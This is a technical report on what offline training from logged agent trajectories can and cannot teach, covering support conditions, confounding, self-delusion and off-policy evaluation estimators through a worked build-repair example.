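# What offline agent training on logged trajectories cannot teach about consequences

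## What a log of an agent's actions records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a program that works on a task step by step, taking an action, observing what follows, and choosing the next action. Offline training teaches the agent from a fixed set of records of earlier attempts by people or other programs, and the agent takes no actions itself during training. In the late 1980s, researchers used recordings of human drivers to teach a neural network to steer a van. Developers now use the same idea to train many of the language-model agents that write code, search the web and operate software.

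A log shows what happened after the actions an agent took, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently. An agent trained on the log will at some point need that missing information if it has to do better than the examples. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is, and their disagreement is hard to follow without a few definitions.

### States, actions and policies

This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how programs learn to act for reward. A *state* is the situation in which the agent has to choose, and an *action* is what it chooses. For a language agent, states include webpage contents and tool outputs, and actions include clicks, tool calls and generated text (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Learning via Early Experience*). A *reward* is a number that scores the result. A *policy* is the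 rule by which the agent chooses, written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s.

One attempt at a task leaves a *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of states, actions and results. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the probability of a trajectory as a long product, which (leaving out the rewards) looks like this:

p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

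Replacing the agent changes the π terms but not the T terms, which describe how the world responds to actions. For example, T(s₁|s₀,a₀) is the probability that taking action a₀ in state s₀ leads to state s₁. Because T stays the same, old trajectories can be informative about a new policy, but a trajectory samples T only at the states and actions it passed through.

A *log* is a set of trajectories that the learner cannot add to. The *logging policy*, which many papers call the behaviour policy, is the human or machine policy that chose the actions in the log. The *target policy* is the new policy whose results somebody wants to predict or improve.

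In ordinary supervised learning, a model's outputs don't affect which inputs it sees next. A classifier that labels a photograph of a cat "dog" still gets the same next photograph, whereas an agent that deletes a file then faces a folder without that file. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) counts an output as an action because it changes what the program perceives later. Supervised learning also usually assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, pointed out that acting breaks this assumption, because an agent's earlier choices affect which examples it meets.

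### A log of failed builds

Suppose a company wants an agent that repairs failed software builds. A build compiles a program's source code and runs its tests. It can fail because of a bug, because a test fails at random, or because the outside packages the program uses conflict. Many projects have a lock file that specifies the exact version of each package to use. Deleting this file makes the build tool choose versions again, which can fix a conflict or create several new ones.

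The company's log contains 1,000 decisions in the state "a test has failed". The reward is 1 if the action repairs the build and 0 if it doesn't.

| Action | Times taken | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the code | 900 | 540 | 60% |
| Rerun the test | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Delete the lock file | 0 | none on record | unknown |

The logging policy edited with probability 0.9, reran with probability 0.1, and never deleted the lock file. Its average reward was 570/1,000, or 0.57. A target policy that always edits should get about 0.60, as long as the edits and reruns were used on the same kinds of failures. If engineers reran only the tests they already suspected of failing at random, the success rates for edits and reruns would apply to different kinds of failures. The log alone can't limit the range of possible success rates for a target policy that always deletes the lock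 file, because the 1,000 records are equally consistent with 0% and 100%.

A log leaves out untried actions and, less obviously, the states that only those actions would lead to. Once the lock file is deleted, the agent may face a project with thirty upgraded packages and error messages that appear nowhere in the log. Even if a colleague assured the company that deletion usually works out in the end, the agent would have no example of what to do next, because the log contains no actions taken in those states.

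Some logs leave out only the results of untried actions. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of online advertising, where the choice of advertisement affects whether this visitor clicks but not who visits next. Problems like this are called contextual bandits. The log doesn't show whether the visitor would have clicked on a different advertisement, but no choice of advertisement can lead the system into situations the log doesn't cover. In build repair, and in most tasks people want agents to do, the log can lack both the results of untried actions and the situations those actions would lead to.

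### What real logs contain

Real logs are much more detailed than the example with three named actions. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a log for agents that work at a computer's command line. At each turn, the model writes an analysis, a plan and some commands, and a surrounding program runs the commands and returns the terminal's output. In such a log, "edit the code" covers thousands of different edits, and hardly any of them occurs twice. Almost every exact action is therefore untried, and any use of the log depends on treating some actions as alike.

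*SWE-Critix* (2026), a paper on training models to judge coding attempts, uses a public collection of 258,000 trajectories from one large model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. About 155,000 passed the tests and 103,000 failed. The failures are useful because they record what follows a bad move, but they all come from one model, and a smaller model that learns from them may make different bad moves.

Developers often discard failures before training. For *SearchArt* (2026), a web-search agent, the developers kept only trajectories whose final answer a judging model marked correct, then dropped any in which more than 20% of the tool calls had failed. Such filtering is useful because, as *SWE-Lego* (2026) points out, even successful trajectories contain mistakes, which a model may learn to copy. But it also leaves fewer states in which something has just gone wrong, widening the gap the logging policy had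 already left in the log.

How the logging policy carries out a task, apart from whether it succeeds, also determines what a model can learn from the log. Yang and colleagues took four large models, kept about 8,100 successful trajectories from each on a common set of tasks, and trained the same two small models on each set. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with 69.4% against 39.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but its trajectories were the worst for training. The larger of the two small models scored 15.5% after training on Claude's trajectories and 20.6% after training on DeepSeek's.

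They favour the explanation that DeepSeek more often looked before it acted. In its trajectories, 13.4% of actions came after a command that inspected the relevant file or folder, compared with 2.5% in Claude's. To test this, they hid some turns from the student during training. Hiding turns with relevant inspections lowered the student's score by 3.4 percentage points, while hiding the same number of random turns lowered it by 1.5. These differences are modest and come from one benchmark, but they are consistent with the idea that when an expert skips checks, its log records less about the environment.

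### Three uses of a log

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict the logged actions. For language models, this is supervised fine-tuning on trajectories. It does not use the reward unless someone first filters the trajectories by it. An agent trained this way on the build log would edit 90% of the time and rerun 10%, or roughly 95% and 5% if the developers kept only the 570 successes. Neither set of training data would include an example of deleting the lock file.

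*Offline reinforcement learning* uses only the log to search for the policy that earns the most reward. On the build log, it would move from the 90/10 mixture towards always editing. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Levine, Kumar and colleagues describe the task as answering "what if" questions, since a policy must differ from the logged behaviour somewhere to beat it.

Developers can also use the log to train a *world model*, a learned simulator that takes a state and an action and predicts what follows. An agent can then plan with the simulator or practise inside it. The world model will predict the result of deleting the lock file just as it predicts the result of any other action, but the build log contains nothing to check that prediction against.

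In on-policy training, by contrast, the policy being trained produces the trajectories, so the data change as the policy does. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes one such system, in which a client program starts an episode, submits actions to a server that runs the environment, and receives the results. A build-repair agent trained this way might delete the lock file, get errors, and have to continue from there.

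An on-policy learner may also never try some actions, because it tries only those its current policy makes reasonably likely. An action with a probability of one in a million will probably stay untried. But the developer can address this, for instance by making the agent explore more, which isn't possible when the agent learns from a fixed log.

Much practical work falls between these extremes. *Off-policy* learning usually means reusing data from other policies, including earlier versions of the learner, often while still collecting more. This report follows Levine and colleagues in using "offline" only when data collection has stopped for good.

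### Who still trains on fixed logs

Language agents are most often trained by having a small model copy the actions of a large one. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) calls this the dominant pattern in agent fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues likewise write that most current language agents depend on supervised fine-tuning with expert data. The training sets keep growing, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports fine-tuning on about 430,000 trajectories, most of them from one model, GLM-5.2.

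Cost explains much of why teams train agents on logged trajectories instead of by reinforcement learning. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, built a coding agent with 32 billion parameters by fine-tuning alone, for about $2,000, and estimate that reaching the same performance by reinforcement learning would have cost 26 times as much. Reinforcement learning needs sealed-off environments in which the agent can run code, and a system for coordinating thousands of attempts with the updates to the model. It also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, since a weak one learns little from attempts that mostly fail. A small team can avoid these requirements if it has a strong teacher model to copy.

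Outside language models, the motive for offline training is more often safety. A hospital cannot let a half-trained policy treat patients, but it has treatment histories, in which the logged actions are physicians' choices. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, names health care, driving and recommender systems as fields where running an unqualified policy is risky or expensive. Robots can often practise, but practice is slow, and a robot that has to work in many different homes needs so much of it that it becomes too expensive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists robotics, medical decisions and recommendation among the main uses of offline methods.

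The leading language agents, by contrast, also learn by acting. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a set of specialists, each by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning, and then merging more than ten of them into a single student. The student learned from the specialists' predictions on trajectories it had generated itself. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes long-running reinforcement learning for a coding agent in executable software environments, and argues that the main obstacle to better agents is training infrastructure. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on investment in a start-up that builds simulated jobs for agents to learn in.

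Even very small models can follow this route. In *ZeroHero* (2026), agents with at most 50 million parameters first imitate a larger model's successful trajectories and then practise in the same environment for reward. Nearly everyone starts from a log, so the practical question is what an agent still lacks if its training stops there. Shen and colleagues, who have every reason to favour fine-tuning, concede that a student rarely becomes much better than its teacher, and that reinforcement learning may be the only way for a model with no stronger teacher to improve.

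### Five views of the limit

One view is that the effects of untried actions stay unknown however large the log grows. On this view, data about edits and reruns can't be used to learn what deletion does unless the logging policy had some chance of deleting, a requirement called the support condition.

Researchers can use a log to answer many useful questions within its coverage, with the help of statistical tools such as importance weights. These weights count each logged result more or less heavily according to how likely the target policy was to take the same action.

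Many designers of offline algorithms conclude from this that an agent should stay close to the logged actions, even though it may miss a better one.

Others hold that an agent must act to learn recovery, because it needs to recover from its own errors. They favour methods such as DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the agent reaches.

The most optimistic view is that large models generalise to untried actions, because a model trained on thousands of discussions of lock files can already predict fairly well what happens when someone deletes one.

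## The view that the effects of untried actions stay unknown

According to this view, the effects of an untried action stay unknown even if the log is infinitely long, because every record comes from the same logging policy, and that policy never takes the action. More records would help only with the uncertainty that comes from having a short log, such as one of 1,000 decisions.

### Two worlds with the same log

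In two hypothetical versions of the company's build system, edits and reruns work identically, but deleting the lock file always repairs a failed build in one and never does in the other. The company's logging policy never deletes the file in either version, so the product that gives a trajectory's probability never includes the response to deletion. Every possible log therefore has the same probability in both versions.

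A learning algorithm takes a log and returns an estimate or a policy. If both worlds produce the same logs with the same probabilities, the algorithm returns the same answers with the same probabilities in both. The success rate of a policy that always deletes is 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so any estimate the algorithm returns is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. A larger neural network doesn't help, because the argument applies to any learning algorithm.

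Algorithms that learn a policy have the same trouble. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves this for problems with a single decision, using a standard method that weights the logged rewards and adds nothing for untried actions. In the worst case, where every logged action earns the lowest possible reward and every untried action the highest, the method can choose a policy that never takes a good action, even with unlimited data.

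Counting untried actions as zero can also make a policy look too good. In another of their examples, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy averages −0.1 while a bad one averages −0.7. If the bad policy chooses untried actions 60% of the time and they all earn −1, counting them as zero raises its score to −0.1, the same as the good policy's.

### Support and overlap

The *support condition* rules these cases out. For one decision, with π as the target policy and π₀ as the logging policy, it requires for every state s and action a:

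if π(a|s) > 0, then π₀(a|s) > 0.

The condition depends on both the logging policy and the target policy, so the same log can support one target and not another. The build log, for example, supports a policy that always edits but not one that deletes the lock file once in a hundred decisions.

In longer tasks the log must also contain the states that the target policy reaches. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, express this with visit frequencies:

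d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

The quantity d^π(s,a) is how often policy π is in state s and takes action a there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to one. In these terms, the support condition is that if d^π(s,a) > 0, then d^π₀(s,a) > 0.

One untried action can therefore leave the log with no data on anything that follows it, unless the logging policy reached the same states another way. For example, if engineers sometimes lost the lock file while merging code, the log may show how they cleaned up afterwards, but it won't show how often deleting the file fixes a failed build.

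Even a small chance of taking an untried action adds up over a long task. If a policy has a 5% chance of taking one at each of 20 steps, about 64% of its trajectories will contain at least one. Without further assumptions, the log contains no information about how those trajectories end.

*Overlap* is the stronger requirement that the logging probabilities are not close to zero. Suppose the logging policy deletes the lock file once in 10,000 decisions. The support condition holds, but a log of 1,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of containing no deletion. In *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010) address this by comparing the learned policy only with policies whose actions all had a logging probability above a threshold τ. Their error bound grows in proportion to 1/τ.

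More data can make up for poor overlap but not for missing support. In a simple case from *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026), each trajectory has probability p of containing the one observation that separates two candidate worlds. If the worlds are equally likely beforehand, the chance of picking the wrong one after n trajectories is ½(1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in 10,000, this chance falls from 0.45 after 1,000 trajectories to 0.003 after 50,000, but when p is zero it stays at one half however many trajectories there are.

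### A range instead of a number

Suppose a target policy edits with probability 0.8 and deletes the lock file with probability 0.2. If its edits succeed at the logged rate of 0.60, they contribute 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48 to the policy's success rate. If deletion succeeds at an unknown rate x, the policy's success rate is 0.48 + 0.2x. Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, that rate lies between 0.48 and 0.68.

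Going from 1,000 records to a million would cut the standard error of the 0.48 from about 1.3 percentage points to 0.04, but the two ends would still be 20 points apart.

Statisticians call this *partial identification*. A quantity is partially identified if even unlimited data of the same kind would only confine it to a range. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990, and Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) apply the idea to logs in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*. They split a policy's value into a part that comes from supported actions, which enough logged data would determine exactly, and a part that comes from unsupported ones. For the unsupported part, they substitute the lowest possible reward to get a lower bound and the highest to get an upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, multiplied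 by how often the target policy takes unsupported actions.

Such a range is sometimes enough for a decision, though not in this case. The logging policy's success rate of 0.57 lies between 0.48 and 0.68, so nobody can tell from the log whether the new policy would be an improvement. But a policy that deletes only 2% of the time and otherwise edits must have a success rate between 0.588 and 0.608, which is higher than 0.57 even if every deletion fails. The same is true of any such policy that deletes less than 5% of the time.

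A few real trials would narrow the range far more than a longer log, though the company would then no longer be working purely offline. After fifty actual deletions, it could estimate the 80/20 policy's success rate to within about four percentage points. Li and colleagues designed a method that runs a limited number of trials on the states and actions that the target policy visits often and the log covers poorly.

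### Logs from policies that never vary

Support is scarcest when the logging policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a website that lists three items. The items have six possible orders, and the logging policy always uses the same one. A new policy would use that order 10% of the time, so the order's importance weight is 0.1/1.0 = 0.1. The new policy would use the other five orders 90% of the time, but they never appear in the log, and computing their weights would require dividing by zero.

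Other variation can sometimes replace the missing randomness. Strehl and colleagues point out that a policy that always shows one advertisement on Monday and another on Tuesday can count as choosing at random if the same number and sort of visitors come on both days. A company that replaced one build agent with another might use its logs this way if the kinds of failures didn't change at the same time.

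Tanaka and colleagues instead use the unpredictability of visitors, who may click on any item in a list even when the order is fixed. Their estimate is unbiased if every item that visitors might click under the new policy had some chance of a click under the old one, and if the expected reward, such as a purchase, depends only on the clicked item and not on the others in the list. If the old policy never displayed an item, the method has no clicks from which to estimate that item's reward.

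*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that offer help without waiting for a request. Staying silent is also an action, and when such an agent does so, its log doesn't show whether the user needed help. Developers who treat accepted offers as the reward may therefore train an agent to offer help when people find it easy to accept, and to overlook others who would have benefited.

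### When the logger knew something the log leaves out

Even a log with full support can mislead if the logger acted on information missing from the log. A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded factor that affects both the choice of action and the result.

Suppose the company's builds depend on a package server, and that the server was down during 180 of the 1,000 failures. Engineers could see this on a status page, and when it happened they often left the code alone and reran the test. The log doesn't include the server's status. The full picture, with rates that we can take as the true ones, looks like this:

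| Server | Edits that worked | Reruns that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 528 of 800 (66%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Down | 12 of 100 (12%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Total, as logged | 540 of 900 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Reruns did better than edits whether the server was working or down. Edits look twice as good in the totals only because engineers mostly edited when the server was working. Always rerunning would succeed at a rate of 0.82 × 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.61, and always editing at a rate of 0.82 × 0.66 + 0.18 × 0.12 = 0.56. Developers who trained an agent on the totals would teach it the worse action, and a longer log would only make them more confident in that choice.

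Manski's reasoning still gives valid bounds here, but they are wide. The log contains 30 successful reruns, and reruns might have worked in all or none of the 900 cases where engineers edited. Without assumptions about the hidden factor, always rerunning would succeed between 3% and 93% of the time, and always editing would succeed between 54% and 64% of the time.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe a medical example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and only those patients develop hypertension. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of the others. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. Yet the drug looks excellent in the observed data, because 74% of treated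 patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones.

In this example, a log that also recorded hypertension would be enough to recover the right answer, because nothing else influenced both the doctors' choices and survival. Such a variable is harder to find when people produce the log, since they look at status pages, talk to colleagues and remember what happened last week. If a program produced the log, developers can avoid the problem by keeping every input the program received. The problem can return if they trim the data, for instance by leaving the teacher model's instructions out of what they give the student.

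### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim and colleagues also proved a general result about what can be learned from observation. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they distinguish questions about seeing ("How often do patients who took the drug survive?"), doing ("How many would survive if everyone took it?") and imagining ("Would this patient, who took the drug and died, have lived without it?").

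They describe the world by a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that determine each variable from other variables and hidden random inputs. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* is that, for almost all such models, complete knowledge about seeing does not determine the answers about doing, nor does complete knowledge about doing determine the answers about imagining. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

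One of their examples, slightly simplified, uses two hidden coin tosses for each patient. Patients take a treatment if their two coins match, and recover if their first coin shows heads. The treatment does nothing, so half the patients would recover if everyone took it. A second version adds a rule that the treatment cures patients whose first coin shows tails and whose second shows heads. These patients' coins don't match, so none of them takes the treatment, and the data are the same in both versions. But if everyone took the treatment, three quarters would recover in the second version.

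*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies a finite version of this problem, in which models share the same history but respond differently to an intervention. It measures how far beyond observation one must go to tell them apart.

We can still learn the effects of actions from some logs. If the logging policy chose actions at random, with probabilities that depended only on recorded states, the log amounts to a randomised experiment on the actions the policy tried. We can then estimate the effects of at least those actions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, and much of their chapter is about assumptions that make causal conclusions possible.

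Questions about imagining, such as what would have happened under a different action, are hard even for an agent that can act. In two of the chapter's worlds, every possible experiment gives the same result, yet in one a particular patient would have died without the treatment, and in the other the treatment killed them. A software agent can answer such questions more easily than a doctor if it can restore a build to exactly its earlier state and try something else.

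### Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

Another problem appears when an agent trained to predict a log starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this *self-delusion* and explains it with an example. There are two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The log contains only the expert's choice and what was inside, so every record ends with a prize.

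A sequence model, which predicts each item from the items before it as language models do, can learn this log perfectly. It will predict that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. If the model then takes the expert's place, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

The mistake is to treat the model's choice like the expert's. When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

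P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The expert's choice is good evidence, because it depended on where the prize was. The model's choice didn't, so it should leave the probabilities as they were:

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½.

The "do" is Pearl's notation for an action that somebody imposes from outside, as opposed to one that they merely observe.

The error can persist even after bad results. In another of their examples, a gambler faces five slot-machine arms, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an agent imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, the probability it assigns to arm 3 being the best rises from 0.20 to 0.33 despite the loss. If it counts only the missing payout,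 the probability falls to 0.08.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method. The agent that treated its own pulls as evidence mostly pulled a wrong arm in two of its three runs. The corrected agent chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten pulls in all three runs. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

The build log could cause the same error. In the outage example, 80 of the 100 reruns happened while the server was down. An agent might rerun a test for no reason and then behave as if there were an 80% chance of an outage, when the real chance is 18%. It might then wait for a server that is working.

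More demonstrations would not solve this problem, even if the log contained every possible sequence. To train the agent correctly, Ortega and colleagues let it choose its own action and then ask the expert what the expert would have done. With a fixed log, the agent will sometimes choose a different action from the recorded one, and the rest of the recording then no longer applies. The developer can't switch to another recording that begins with the agent's choice, because the prize may have been in a different box in that recording.

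This problem goes away, however, when the agent can see what the expert knew or work it out from its observations. An agent that reads the server's status page does not have to guess from its own reruns whether there is an outage. This may partly explain why trajectories with more inspection commands made better training data in Yang and colleagues' experiments, though they did not test that explanation.

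### Real environments have structure

The two worlds at the start are artificial. Nobody thinks that deleting a lock file either always works or never does, and real build systems aren't designed to fool learning algorithms. The mathematics allows for more realistic assumptions about deletion. Each one rules out some of the worlds that fit the log, and enough of them leave a single answer.

One could assume that the engineers were competent and avoided deletion because it works less well than editing. Deletion would then succeed at most 60% of the time, and the range for the 80/20 policy would shrink from 0.48–0.68 to 0.48–0.60. The assumption is reasonable if the engineers had tried deletion before, but much less so if they never deleted lock files because a company rule forbade it.

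Khan and colleagues assume *smoothness*, meaning that the same action has similar results in similar states. Suppose a different log contains deletions, but only in projects with up to 50 packages, and deletion works half the time in 50-package projects. If each additional package changes the success rate by at most one percentage point, deletion works between 30% and 70% of the time in a project with 70 packages. If edits still succeed 60% of the time there, the policy that chooses edits 80% of the time and deletions 20% of the time succeeds between 54% and 62% of the time. Analysts have to base the one-point limit on knowledge about builds, and they can vary it to see how much their conclusion depends on it. Smoothness across states doesn't help when the log contains no deletions.

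To learn about an action that nobody tried in any state, one needs an assumption that connects different actions. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, study one such assumption:

T(s′|s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s′|s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s′|s,a)

The features φ are known in advance, and the d numbers θ are unknown but the same for all states and actions. A log can therefore determine θ without containing every action, as long as its data are varied enough.

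Suppose deletion is known to behave like an equal mixture of an edit and a rerun. With no hidden confounding, its success rate is halfway between 0.60 and 0.30, or 0.45, and the 80/20 policy succeeds at a rate of exactly 0.57. If the mixture were three parts edit to one part rerun, the policy's rate would be 0.585. The build log fits both mixtures equally well, so the answer depends on the choice of features. Zhang and Sinclair note that their model includes the ordinary case, which has a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state. In that case the actions share no parameters, and the effect of deletion is as unknown as before.

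Handling hidden confounding requires an assumption about the logger. The simplest is that the log contains everything that influenced both the choice of action and the result. Tang and colleagues list this as a condition for log-based evaluation, along with support and complete records of actions, probabilities and outcomes. Alternatively, a researcher can draw a diagram of which variables affect which others, and can sometimes use Pearl's rules to work out an action's effect even when a confounder is unrecorded. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the agent needs hypotheses about what the expert knew to avoid self-delusion.

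Researchers can also replace the target policy with one that the log supports, as *DOLCE* (2025) describes. Sachdeva and colleagues consider a simple version that removes unsupported actions and rescales the remaining probabilities. This turns the 80/20 policy into one that always edits, with a success rate of 0.60. That policy may be a good one, but its success rate does not measure the effects of deletion.

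A log can contradict some of these assumptions. For example, if neighbouring projects in the log have very different success rates, a tight smoothness limit must be wrong. But no test on the log can confirm an assumption about deletion, because the log would be the same whatever deletion does. Knowledge about deletion has to come from somewhere else, such as the build tool's documentation, an engineer who has tried it, or the text that a language model learned from before it was trained on the log.

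## The view that logs can answer questions within their coverage

The build log contains 900 edits and 100 reruns, so we can learn about both without outside knowledge. People who hold this view think most practical questions are also about actions already in the log. A company with a working agent usually wants to change how often, or in which situations, the agent takes familiar actions. It rarely wants the agent to do something nobody has done before. If the support condition holds, the company can estimate how well the changed policy would do without running it. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*, and its main idea is older than reinforcement learning.

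### From farm surveys to logs

In 1952 the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a method for surveys that sample some units more often than others. Suppose an agricultural office visits half of the large farms in a county and a tenth of the small ones. To estimate the county's total harvest, it multiplies the harvest of each large farm it visited by 2 and of each small farm it visited by 10, then adds the results. A farm with harvest y and probability p of being visited adds y/p to the total if the office visits it and nothing otherwise. On average it adds p × y/p = y, so the estimated total is right on average even though the office never saw most of the farms.

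Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, credit Horvitz and Thompson with *inverse propensity weighting*, the method that analysts now use on logs. For each failed build, the logging policy chooses one of several possible actions with probability π₀(a|s), and the log records only that action's result. Dividing the logged reward r by π₀(a|s) corrects for the uneven sampling, and multiplying by π(a|s) counts the action as often as the target policy would take it. The combined factor is the importance weight, w = π(a|s)/π₀(a|s), and the estimate is the average of w × r over all records.

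To see why this works, write r(s,a) for the average reward of action a in state s. The average of w × r in that state is then

Σₐ π₀(a|s) × [π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)] × r(s,a) = Σₐ π(a|s) × r(s,a).

The logging probabilities cancel, leaving the target policy's average reward. The estimator is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average. The cancellation works only if the support condition holds.

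Suppose the company is considering a policy that edits and reruns half the time each.

| Action | Successes in the log | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 540 | 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 | 300 |
| Rerun | 30 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | 150 |

The weighted successes total 450 over 1,000 records, which gives the new policy an estimated success rate of 0.45. The average in the log is 0.57, so the company can reject the new policy without trying it on any builds.

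With one state and two actions, averaging 0.60 and 0.30 gives the same answer. Weights become useful when the states are too varied to put in a table. Computing them requires only the probabilities that the two policies gave to the logged action, so the analyst doesn't need a theory about which builds are hard to repair.

### What the weights cost

Each rerun now counts nine times as much as an edit, and half of the total weight rests on 100 records. Analysts measure this loss with the *effective sample size*:

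(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 2,778 = 360.

The 1,000 logged decisions give an estimate of the new policy's success rate about as precise as 360 decisions by the new policy itself would. The standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 decisions by the new policy.

Dividing 1,000 by the average squared weight, 2.78, also gives 360. This average, also called the second moment, measures how badly the log matches the target policy. Li and colleagues use the equivalent quantity for longer tasks to decide where a limited number of real trials would help most. They prove that it limits the mean squared error of the estimate.

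Correcting for a confounder can reduce the effective sample size further. In the package-server outage example, if the log recorded whether the server was working, the analyst could use separate logging probabilities for when it was working and when it was down. The weighted estimate for the half-and-half policy would then be 0.586, which is correct in that version of the example, instead of 0.45. But engineers reran only 20 of the 820 tests that failed while the server was working, so each of those reruns would get a weight of 20.5, and the effective sample size would fall to 114.

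Analysts have two common ways of reducing the effect of large weights, and both introduce some bias. The milder one is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which makes the weights *self-normalised*. In the build log, the sum is exactly 1,000. A different log might by chance contain 120 reruns and 880 edits, and its weights would add up to 1,089. If every repair in that log had worked, the plain estimate of the new policy's success rate would be an impossible 109%, and the self-normalised estimate would be 100%.

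Thomas and Brunskill (2016) explain in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting bias pulls the estimate for a target policy towards the logging policy's success rate, most strongly when the log is small. When the log has only one record, its self-normalised weight is 1 whatever the action was, so the method estimates the logging policy's success rate. As records accumulate, the average estimate moves towards the target policy's success rate. For the half-and-half policy, it would be 0.57 with one record, 0.55 with two and 0.48 with ten, approaching 0.45 as the log grows.

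The harsher remedy is to *clip* the weights. One method, mentioned by Dudík and colleagues, is to raise any logging probability below some floor to that floor. With a floor of 0.25, each rerun gets a weight of 2 instead of 5. The standard error falls from 2.7 points to 1.3, but the estimate also falls, to 0.36, because the successful reruns now count for less. Clipping makes the estimate less accurate overall with 1,000 records, but with ten it would reduce the typical error from about 0.27 to 0.15. It is worthwhile when noise is a bigger problem than the bias it introduces, so it makes sense to clip less when the log is large.

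### Adding a model and checking it

An analyst can also avoid weights by training a model r̂(s,a) to predict the reward of each action, then averaging its predictions over the actions the target policy would take. This is the *direct method*. Its estimates vary little from one log to another, but they are wrong wherever the model is wrong, and the model may fit best on states and actions that are rare under the target policy.

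Suppose the company's model predicts success rates of 0.6 for edits and 0.5 for reruns. The direct method gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 for the half-and-half policy, which is ten percentage points too high because the model's prediction for reruns is too high.

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's answer and adds the model's weighted errors on the logged actions:

estimate = average over the log of [ r̂(s,π) + w × (r − r̂(s,a)) ].

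Here r̂(s,π) is the model's prediction for the target policy as a whole, 0.55 in the example. The model predicts 540 successful edits, matching the log, so edits need no correction. It predicts 50 successful reruns, but the log contains 30, an error of −20. Each rerun has a weight of 5, so the correction is 5 × (−20)/1,000 = −0.10, and the estimate is again 0.45.

The name refers to a guarantee that the estimate is right on average if either the weights or the model is right. If the weights are right, the average of w × r̂(s,a) equals r̂(s,π), by the same cancellation as before. The two model terms then cancel, leaving only the average of w × r, however poor the model is. If the model is right, the errors r − r̂(s,a) average zero for every action, and they still average zero when multiplied by the wrong weights. For this to hold, the analyst should fit the model on different records from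 the ones used to correct it. Otherwise the model may have memorised the results that should reveal its errors.

Dudík and colleagues also worked out what happens when both parts are wrong. Writing π̂₀ for the analyst's guess at the logging probability, the bias is the target policy's average of

(1 − π₀/π̂₀) × (r̂ − r).

The two errors multiply, so two small errors produce a very small bias, but larger ones can still distort the estimate. If the analyst believed that the logging policy reran tests 20% of the time instead of 10%, half of the model's error on reruns would remain, and the doubly robust estimate would be 0.50. Using the same wrong probabilities without the model would give 0.41, which is slightly closer to the truth. None of the three methods is always the most accurate.

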